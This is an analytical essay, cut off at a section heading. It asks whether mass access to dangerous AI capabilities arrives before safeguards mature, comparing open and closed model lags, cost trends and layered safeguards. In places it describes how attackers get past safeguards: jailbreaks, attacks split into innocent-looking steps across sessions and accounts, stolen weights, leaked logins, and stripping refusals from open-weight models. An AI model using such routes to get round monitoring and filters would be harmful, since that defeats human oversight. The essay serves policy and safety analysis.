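# Does mass access to AI capabilities arrive only after safety techniques mature?

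## What does the claim say, and how can it be tested?

Many plans for managing artificial intelligence assume that by the time a dangerous AI capability is cheap and open to everyone, the techniques for controlling it will work. For example, a developer might build a model that can break into computer networks. At first, only that developer and a few partners can use it. Then other companies catch up, prices fall, and eventually anyone can have the same ability. The plans assume that engineers and governments will finish the protections before that happens.

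Bicycle locks make a simple comparison. A workshop invents a tool that opens any ordinary lock in seconds, and a few years later hobby shops sell copies for the price of a pump. Cyclists are fine if most bikes already have a lock that resists the tool by then, but not if the better locks arrive a year later. Which comes first depends on how fast the tool gets cheap and how fast people replace their locks, and those two speeds are largely unrelated.

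A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Users can reach a *closed model* only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor them, refuse requests, ban accounts and withdraw the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights") of an *open-weight model*, run them and modify them, and nobody can undo the release. Most of the capabilities at issue are *dual-use*, meaning they have both beneficial and harmful uses. For example, a model that can find a security hole for a system's owner can also find it for an attacker.

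A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop a capability from doing harm. Closed models usually have several layers of safeguards. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) lists four on its Responsible Scaling Policy page: access rules that vary with the type of user, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to do what its training should prevent). Other safeguards operate outside the AI system, such as software patches or the screening of DNA orders.

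### The rungs of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted AI systems into six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. When assessing misuse, it helps to regroup these levels by who can access the capability.

| Rung | Who can use the capability | Do the developer's controls apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | Security teams and others whom the developer has approved (*managed access*) | Yes, and the developer knows each user |
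| Account | Anyone who signs up for a closed model | Yes |
| Rented hardware | Anyone who can download weights and pay for cloud computing | No |
| Home computer | Anyone with a good consumer machine | No |

*Mass access* begins when anyone with modest money and skill can use the capability. That can happen through an account, with the provider's controls in place, or on rented hardware, without them, and the two events need separate dates. The lower two rungs of the table are separate because, as Solaiman pointed out, ordinary consumer machines are unlikely to run large models. Solaiman also noted that downloading a model makes it easier for users to weaken or disable controls such as content filters.

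Leaks can widen access to a model sooner than its developer planned. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Meta's language model Llama leaked one week after Meta made it available to researchers on request (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024).

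Mass access can come some time after a model's weights are released, so it is also a mistake to treat the release date as the date the public gained the capability. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release from access, which also depends on resources, ease of use and whether the system is good enough for the job. A file that takes a specialist a week to get running is not yet accessible to the public. Access can then spread suddenly when somebody writes a convenient program around the weights. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on its early language model GPT-2, gave two precedents: the DeepFakes app and LOIC, a program for flooding websites with traffic. In both cases, an easy interface opened a harmful technique to people who lacked the skill to build it.

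### Three dates

For any one capability, let F be the date of its first demonstration, A the date of mass access, and M the date a mature safeguard is in place. The *adaptation buffer* is A − F. The term comes from *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who describes it as a limited window in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can still build defences.

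The claim holds for a capability only if M ≤ A. This is the same as M − F ≤ A − F, which means that the time it takes to build and deploy the safeguard must be no longer than the buffer. The buffer's length alone therefore doesn't determine whether the claim holds. A six-month buffer is enough if the safeguard takes three months, but even a ten-year buffer is too short if it takes twelve years.

The test follows one fixed level of capability because matching any particular past level gets cheaper, while training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year. Toner observes that a task which once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, according to figures that Bernardi and colleagues collect, and two years later the company Mosaic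 offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Unless somebody stops this process, mass access eventually arrives for almost every capability.

In an invented case, a developer demonstrates a closed model in March 2027 (F) that can imitate a person's voice well enough to pass a bank's telephone identity check. In September 2027 the model becomes available to anyone with an account, with a filter that blocks impersonation and withstands expert attack. In June 2028 a different developer releases an open-weight model with the same skill, which anyone can run on rented hardware. By March 2029 that model runs on a home computer. The banks finish replacing their voice checks in December 2028.

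The claim holds on the account rung, because the filter covered the only route the public had. By June 2028 the filter was as strong as ever but hardly mattered, because criminals could use the other model. Access without a provider's controls came 15 months after F, but the banks needed 21 months, so the claim fails by six months. If mass access were dated from the home computer instead, the buffer would be 24 months and the claim would hold on the same facts. Anyone arguing about whether "safety came first" therefore has to specify the rung.

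In practice, F is hard to date when the tests are poor. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. This rules out a strong argument that the risk is low, but doesn't show that it is high. Laboratory trials could in principle settle the matter, but they take so long that more powerful models are released before the results are in. A developer may also have a capability in-house for months before anyone else hears of it. Outside defenders cannot use those months, so the public date is usually the relevant one. Toner would start counting even earlier where people can clearly forecast a capability before any model has it.

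### When is a safeguard mature?

M needs a stricter standard than "works". A mature safeguard has *strength* (it resists determined attackers), *coverage* (it applies on nearly every route to the capability) and *durability* (it keeps working after release, once attackers have had time to study it and users may hold their own copies). It must be dependable enough that a government or a hospital could reasonably rely on it, but it need not be perfect.

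A safeguard can do well on one test and badly on another. Suppose a company's filter defeats every attack that experts try for a year. If a rival sells the same capability unfiltered, attackers will switch to the rival, and the filter fails on coverage despite its strength. Bernardi and colleagues expect there will always be some developers who don't use safeguards, partly because safeguards can make a product worse. They cite the French developer Mistral, which released some of its weights without safeguards so that users could "test and refine moderation" themselves. Refusals trained into an open-weight model come with every copy, but they fail on durability because a small team with the weights can cheaply remove them.

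Safeguards outside the model, such as software patches, can stop an attack no matter which model the attacker used. But a patch protects only the machines it is installed on, and organizations with old equipment, like a school with a ten-year-old server, are usually the last to install it.

Because of coverage, a safeguard can also lose M after reaching it, as happened with the voice filter. The safeguard therefore has to be mature on A and afterwards, not just at some moment before A.

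### A generalisation, a forecast or a rule

People who make this claim may mean different things by it. Some are saying that with past technologies, protections usually matured before the public got access. Testing this requires collecting and dating past cases, including those that went badly.

Others mean the claim as a forecast about AI. The historical record is useful for testing that forecast only to the extent that AI resembles the earlier technologies. Even if safety techniques matured before mass access to machines that needed factories and rare materials, that would be weak evidence about a capability that spreads as a file.

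The claim can also be read as a rule that developers or governments should hold A back until M has arrived. The rule can be sound advice even if the forecast is false, and the forecast would come true if everyone followed the rule. But a single capable developer can give the whole world uncontrolled access by publishing its model's weights, so one company's pledge to follow the rule is only modest evidence for the forecast. That evidence is stronger if the company is likely to keep the pledge under pressure and if its competitors have made the same one.

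### Why some expect safety to come first

One reason for optimism is that developers can release models in stages. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, which is weak by present standards. It released the smallest of four versions (124 million parameters) in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full version (1.5 billion parameters) nine months after the first. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain that the delay gave OpenAI time to analyse risks, researchers time to reduce them, and the public time to become more wary of what it reads. They found minimal evidence of misuse. In the same months, though, students at Brown University published a similar model, and a student in Munich who had planned to publish a replica decided not to. Solaiman and colleagues concede that withholding the model was no longer workable, since motivated people could reproduce the results. Staged release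 delays A, but outsiders can shorten the delay, and whether M moves at all depends on what people do with the time.

Companies have also promised to tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 made stricter safeguards mandatory if a model crosses a certain capability level, such as giving useful help towards a biological weapon. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks, and for "Critical" capability it also requires safeguards during development.

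These promises have changed what companies do. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build the filters against chemical and biological weapons that it switched on in May 2025. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an upcoming model, Astra. Within two weeks it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

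But developers weaken these promises when competitors do not make them too. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when it could not keep risks acceptable, reasoning that a developer who stops alone just falls behind. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic kept its existing protections, and they prefer an honest policy to a pledge nobody would have honoured. That seems fair, but it also means that the rule version of the claim has less support now than in 2023.

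*AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a broader argument for optimism that does not depend on promises. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue there that inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products are separate stages, and that different things limit the speed of each. Where mistakes can do serious harm, safety is one of those limits. They compiled about 50 uses of prediction software to make consequential decisions about people, such as criminal risk scoring, and found that most still ran on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. When hospitals did adopt a more complex tool, a sepsis predictor from the company Epic, it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Regulators and customers punish such failures, and Narayanan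 and Kapoor predict that poorly controlled AI will be too error-prone "to make business sense". On this view, M precedes wide use because careful organisations wait for it.

This account of hospitals and airlines is persuasive, but it concerns adoption, and A is a date of availability. The essay itself notes that "adoption is about software use, not availability". A thief with a downloaded model doesn't have to retrain staff, satisfy a regulator or answer for errors, as a hospital does. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Their case on misuse rests instead on defenders getting more out of AI than attackers do, and on investment in defences outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't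 reveal whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so they look to mail filters and browser warnings. Their argument doesn't establish that those defences will be ready by A, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that the work will not happen by itself.

### Why others expect access to come first

In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, gave the classic statement of the opposite expectation, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling quote it in full in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Society could control a technology early on but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time the harms are plain, control has become costly and slow. Collingridge's shorter version appears in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". The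 late difficulty is largely political because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes, groups with an interest in the technology's survival have by then grown up around it and obstruct control.

AI fits the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, the lack of early knowledge, less well than most technologies do, because closed frontier models show in advance what everyone will have later. It fits the second half, the difficulty of late control, better than most. Collingridge called late control expensive, but once weights are public, controlling those copies is close to impossible. One of his remedies was to keep several technical options open, which Genus and Stirling think later writers undervalue. He also gave the better-known advice to prefer decisions that people can correct afterwards, and an open-weight release is among the least correctable.

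Lawyers call their version of this the *pacing problem*. Legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to write a rule and courts take even longer, while the technology speeds up. As a result, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under none. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the problem is real for AI, even on the slow timetable they expect. If M for some capability is a legal duty, such as mandatory screening of orders, the buffer has to be long enough for a legislature to enact it.

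Bernardi and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They distinguish measures that change which capabilities exist and who gets them, such as refusals and restricted release, from *adaptation*, which reduces the harm from a capability that has already spread. The first kind of measure weakens over time. As training gets cheaper, more developers can reach a given level of capability (by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3). A regulator who wanted to control that level would have to supervise ever smaller actors, eventually perhaps private citizens.

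That leaves adaptation, which can act at three points. Against targeted phishing, a company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train the staff and limit who can open sensitive files (defence), or plant false documents so that stolen ones are worth less (remedy). Bernardi and colleagues do not promise that these measures will come in time. They recommend staged release because adaptation needs more time than it would otherwise get, and they point out that society took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood.

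## How long after the first model does everyone get the capability?

For the AI capabilities that researchers have tracked, a downloadable model has usually matched the first closed model within three to ten months. A version that fits on a good home computer has followed within about a year. People who use a model through an account often have no wait, because the developer's public launch may be the first time outsiders see the capability. A safeguard that takes eighteen months to build would come too late for all three kinds of access. Whether the waits stay this short depends on their causes, one of which is that any fixed capability gets cheaper every year.

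### Why old capabilities get cheaper while the frontier gets dearer

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model the cost of training in two steps. A developer spends a sum *i* on computing. The price of chips determines how many operations that sum buys, *g*(*i*), and the quality of the training algorithms determines how much performance *p* comes out of those operations:

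*p* = *f*(*g*(*i*))

Reaching a given level of AI performance gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. Between 2006 and 2021, AI chips doubled in operations per dollar about every two years, which cuts costs by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Between 2012 and 2022, better image-recognition algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy every nine months, a factor of about 2.5 a year. Together, these rates would cut costs by a factor of roughly 3.6 a year, and actual costs fell about that fast. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of about 3.8 a year. The cost of GPT-3's level of performance fell tenfold in two years, or by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

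Falling costs have two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given amount of money buys more performance, so the biggest spenders pull ahead again. Pilz and colleagues take both names from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which made the same argument about training data.

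Suppose training a model with a given capability costs $100 million at first, and that cost falls threefold a year. After two years it is about $11 million, and after four about $1.2 million, which a small company could afford. If the original developer spends $100 million again after two years, it gets a model that would have cost $900 million at the start. In practice it spends more. When Pilz and colleagues wrote, the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The same few companies tend to reach each new capability first, as long as they keep outspending everyone else.

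A lead matters less where a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from a better one. Some harmful uses probably have ceilings too. Once a model writes phishing emails that fool most people, a fraudster has little reason to want a more capable one. Pilz and colleagues also point out that measured performance rises smoothly while practical abilities can appear abruptly, so defenders can't use a smooth cost curve to predict the year a particular skill will appear.

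Those rates are several years old and come mostly from image recognition. Epoch AI's figures for language models allow a rough check. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, scored higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's general index after 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations. The required operations therefore fell sixfold in 21 months, or about 2.8 times a year, before counting any fall in the price of chips. This suggests that the threefold fall in the example is, if anything, a little slow.

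### How a follower catches up in months

Yet training costs are not falling fast enough to fully explain how quickly open models catch up. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, having trained it with an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Three months later, an update to DeepSeek's R1 matched its score on Epoch's index with about an eighth of the computing. If costs fall threefold a year, three months should save about a quarter, not seven eighths. Epoch's estimates for closed models are uncertain, and Anthropic may have trained less efficiently than it could have. But followers also save money because they can build on work others have already done.

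Developers can copy some of a stronger model's capabilities through *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's outputs. They send the stronger model many questions, save the answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. This requires an account with the provider but not the model's weights, so competitors can distill a closed model if its provider sells access to it. The provider can ban accounts that seem to be harvesting answers, but it has to tell them apart from ordinary heavy customers.

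*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a cycle in which a leading company makes an advance, then other developers work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap, with distillation speeding them up. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks people give distillation too much of the credit. Much recent training takes place in simulated tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, that automatically score the model's attempts. Leading American companies pay very high prices for new sets of these tasks, and followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. If distillation is the main reason followers catch up, closed developers could lengthen the lag by policing their accounts, but if Lambert is right, stricter policing would give defenders much less extra time.

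Leading AI developers try to keep their methods secret. When the evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

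Once a well-funded developer trains an equivalent model and publishes the weights, everyone else only has to pay to run it. So downloadable access arrives in months, while training would take years to become affordable to a small company.

### How to measure the lag

The usual method fits in one line. Take an open-weight model released on date *D* with score *S*, find the earliest date *T* on which any closed model scored *S* or more, and subtract:

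lag = *D* − *T*

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by a developer who publishes as yaroslavvb, measures how far open models lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests. It counts only open models that beat every earlier open model, which leaves 23 of the 324 on the list. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, scored 51, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Across all 23 models, the lag ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months.

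Epoch measures the lag differently. For each day in the period, it takes the best open model available and counts the time since the closed frontier was last not significantly better. Suppose a closed model reaches a certain level in January, a better closed model appears in April, and an open model reaches the January level in June. The simple method gives a lag of five months. Epoch's gives two, because the frontier stayed at that level until April, and the figure then rises daily until a better open model comes out. The simple method better matches the adaptation buffer for one fixed capability, because the buffer starts when the capability first appears rather than when a better model comes out.

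To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch also recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results. It counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the reruns, a rule that is generous to open models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5's 150.0 (August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 (November 2025). Allowing for error, it may have matched Gemini 3 Pro too. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag for early 2026 rose from four months to six.

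Every version of the calculation leaves something out, and the simple method omits levels that open models haven't reached. In mid-June 2026, the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The levels from 52 to 60 therefore didn't count toward the average, however long open models would take to reach them. If open developers had stopped releasing models that day, the average would have stayed the same while the real wait grew. Epoch's daily measure handles this better because its lag grows whenever open models stop improving.

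Public tests also make open models look better than they are. Developers can build training tasks that closely resemble a published test, and Lambert thinks the leading Chinese companies focus on benchmarks slightly more than the American ones because they want to appear close behind. He also calls their models "genuinely strong", so this explains only some of their apparent closeness.

Companies also have trained models that they haven't released. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues, so counting from the end of training would add about seven months to any lag measured from its launch. The adaptation buffer starts at public release, so leaving out those months matters mainly for judging how far ahead the companies are.

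### What the measurements show

Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, have both measured the lag more than once. AISI published its main comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. Epoch's figure for hacking skills comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and its estimate for home computers is among the findings collected in *Open-weight models*. The table also includes a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

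| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Hacking skills, open models of January to September | 6 to 10 months |
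| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking skills, Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models that fit on a consumer graphics card | Within a year |

The 17-benchmark comparison measured the time between a closed model passing a score threshold, usually set every five percentage points, and an open model passing the same one. Across roughly 110 such crossings, the lag was almost twice as long on private tests, whose questions developers could not see, as on public ones. Part of that difference may come from the testing itself. Testers often run Chinese open models through third-party hosts to keep the questions private, and a faulty set-up there can lower the score. Even so, anyone planning a defence around Epoch's general figure of four months is probably underestimating the lag. Epoch itself names private tests and unreleased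 models as reasons to think the true gap is larger.

AISI's comparison is the most relevant to misuse because it measures a harmful skill rather than general ability. In one part, models attempted 70 short hacking tasks, with five tries at each. A data analyst with no security training could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest, of which there were only eight, required a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

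The other part tested whether models could carry out a whole attack. AISI built simulated networks, including one called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the best closed models even when it was new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks, because it has few such networks and can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The networks also had no active defenders. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also judged that GLM-5.2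 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, and still well below the strongest closed American models.

AISI's figures for running costs matter as much as the dates, because mass access also depends on price. A full attempt on the simulated networks used up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). At advertised prices, this cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared pairs of models on short tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Prices include profit margins, and AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so the actual computing costs may differ. But attackers pay the advertised price, and within five months DeepSeek V4-Pro's price for the short tasks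 was 45 times lower than Opus 4.5's.

A December update, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the gap was broadly unchanged. On three new networks with stronger security, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June. Moonshot released the model in October and published the weights in November, so a rival service matched the Anthropic model after four months, and anyone could download and keep the weights after five.

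### Why the figures disagree

Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. GLM-5.2, for example, was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, four on AISI's short tasks and almost seven on AISI's simulated networks. Cloutier and colleagues, who used four tests of long jobs such as software engineering and web research, put it six months behind GPT-5.2. How far behind open models are therefore depends on the task, and the lag tends to be larger for longer and less familiar jobs.

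Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is a more extreme case. It scored above Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite, though they still preferred Fable for their own daily work. British and American government testers assessed its hacking ability the same month. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Defenders relying on a general index would have concluded that the buffer was over, when a good part of it remained for this skill.

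A developer can also deliberately lengthen the lag for one skill. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data before publishing the weights. AISI still found that the model matched the best closed models from five months earlier, so the removal cannot have lengthened the lag very much.

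Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues say that it halves with each era of AI development. By their count, open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the era of step-by-step reasoning in September 2024. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Their trend is based on three eras, and if the current lag is six months, it has fallen by less than a third since the previous era, not by half. The lag in the yaroslavvb series also declined, from almost ten months at the end of 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. But Epoch's average rose slightly, and the 17-benchmark comparison found that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since.

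The evidence doesn't settle whether the lag in general ability is growing or shrinking, because the answer depends a good deal on how one scores a single model, DeepSeek's R1. When R1 was released in January 2025, it passed thresholds on several tests that o1-preview had passed 4.3 months before. The 17-benchmark comparison counts those as matches, so its lag is shortest in early 2025. Cloutier and colleagues think R1 was still 12 points short and date the match to the May 2025 update, so by their measure the lag was long then and has fallen since. The evidence for a shrinking lag is stronger for hacking, because AISI compared its own results over time, but most of the narrowing had happened by July 2026.

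The home-computer estimate deserves less weight than the rest because it dates from August 2025, before the long-running agents that now matter most for hacking. Those agents use far more computation per job than a chat does. A model may fit on a consumer graphics card but still take impractically long to finish a task of 100 million tokens, so most misuse of recent open models will probably begin on rented hardware.

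### What a few months amount to

Four months sounds short, but how much weaker a four-month-old model is depends on how fast the frontier moves. METR measures this with a *time horizon*: the length of task, in hours of a skilled human's time, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. With a lag of *L* months and a doubling time of *d*, the frontier's horizon exceeds the open model's by a factor of

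2^(*L*/*d*)

AISI's range for the lag between closed and open models is four to seven months, which implies that the best closed model can manage tasks 2.2 to 3.8 times as long as the best open one can. If the closed model can manage tasks that take a person 16 hours, the open one can manage tasks that take about four to seven hours.

By the same formula, the gap may have grown in capability even though AISI found that it shrank in months. METR (2026) found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 in its original data. At that pace, the lag of six to ten months that AISI measured in 2025 corresponded to a factor of 1.8 to 2.7 in capability. This comparison depends heavily on the earlier doubling time. If it had already fallen to five months by 2025, the factor would have been 2.3 to 4, and the capability gap would have changed little.

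Other measures also suggest that the frontier is advancing faster. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The best score on Epoch's index rose by about 9 points between August 2025 and April 2026, then by about another 15 by November, when Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. Epoch refits the index as it adds results, so scores from different months are not exactly comparable, but refitting is unlikely to explain a change that large.

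Time horizons are still a rough measure. After METR revised its tests in January 2026, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, a factor about as large as the whole effect of a four-month lag. METR had timed humans on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the others. The writer Ramez Naam objects that the tests are much tidier than real work. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google, at a success rate of 80 per cent. The extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This exaggeration would cancel out of the ratio between a closed model's horizon and an open model's if it were constant, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.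 If he is right, a lag of a few months leaves an open model less far behind on real jobs than the formula suggests.

When frontier models improve faster, defenders have more to prepare for in the same amount of time. They still have four to seven months before the weights of an equivalent model are public, but that model adds more to what attackers could already do. A bank that could once spend that half-year preparing for somewhat better phishing may now have to prepare for software that plans and runs a break-in.

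### Faster routes

All these lags are measured to an official release, but some people get a capability sooner. Pilz and colleagues include industrial espionage among the ways that capabilities spread. Someone who steals a closed model's weights effectively has an open-weight model from that day, without the developer's controls. This isn't yet mass access, because a government or criminal group that has gone to such trouble may well keep the weights to itself. But one person can post them for everybody, as happened with Llama.

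Resold accounts and leaked logins give away less, because the developer's controls still apply. But the developer no longer knows who the user is, so identity checks at sign-up no longer protect anything. A login leaked from a vetted security team can turn managed access into something closer to public access. A determined attacker may therefore have a capability months before the public does, as measured by the release lag.

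## How well do the safeguards on closed models hold when they are released?

Experts now need hours to break the strongest safeguards on closed models, which once took minutes. But by late 2025 British government testers had broken every system they had tried, and in mid-2026 an attacker could get past one leading model's safeguards for about $58. Because the public can use a closed model from launch day, attackers can exploit any gap in its safeguards immediately. The developer can at least watch for attacks and repair the gap, which is much of the case for relying on these safeguards.

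### What each layer can catch

Developers train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. This stops people who ask plainly, but works less well on people who persist. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for a fixed set of prompts that attacking programs had written to break earlier models. With all other safeguards off, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the hacking prompts, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If each prompt has a chance *p* of working, an attacker who picks *n* of them at random gets at least one through with probability

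1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A single prompt has an 8.5 per cent chance of succeeding against Astra, so ten independent prompts give the attacker a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. Developers therefore add safeguards that don't depend on the model's own judgement.

Filters are separate, usually smaller AI systems that read the requests and the answers. OpenAI runs them in two tiers. A fast one picks out any conversation that touches on biology or hacking, and a slower one reads those conversations and blocks high-risk answers. For some riskier uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests harmful output is coming, the system pauses the answer until it has been checked again.

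A filter can't determine who is sending a request or why, which is a serious problem in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders do much the same work. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four groups. It blocks plainly criminal work, such as ransomware. It also blocks the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), even though professional testers write them every day, because it can't yet distinguish the professionals from the criminals. It allows many requests to find flaws that other public models can already find, and it tries not to block ordinary secure coding. It also blocks a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests close to the dangerous groups, and widening that margin catches more attacks but annoys more customers.

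When Fable 5's filter blocks a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic found that, as a result, Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. So if the filter holds, account holders using Fable 5 don't get its new hacking capability.

Account monitoring can catch a harmful project that no single message reveals. A user can split an attack into innocent-looking steps and spread them over several sessions or accounts. OpenAI reviews accounts whose behaviour crosses a risk threshold, and can then apply stricter settings, ask the user to apply for vetted access, or ban the account. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attacks afterwards. These measures act more slowly than a filter, so they rarely stop the first harmful answer, though they may stop later ones. A banned user can also come back with somebody else's login.

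The last layer is repairing the safeguards after someone reports a jailbreak. The developer reproduces the jailbreak, changes the safeguards and tests again. In 2025, testers from AISI and staff at OpenAI repeated this process for months, meeting about once a week while the company prepared and released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Some repairs are much quicker. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. But those were partly conventional software flaws, and it is harder to train a filter to recognise a whole class of jailbreaks.

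### How long experts need

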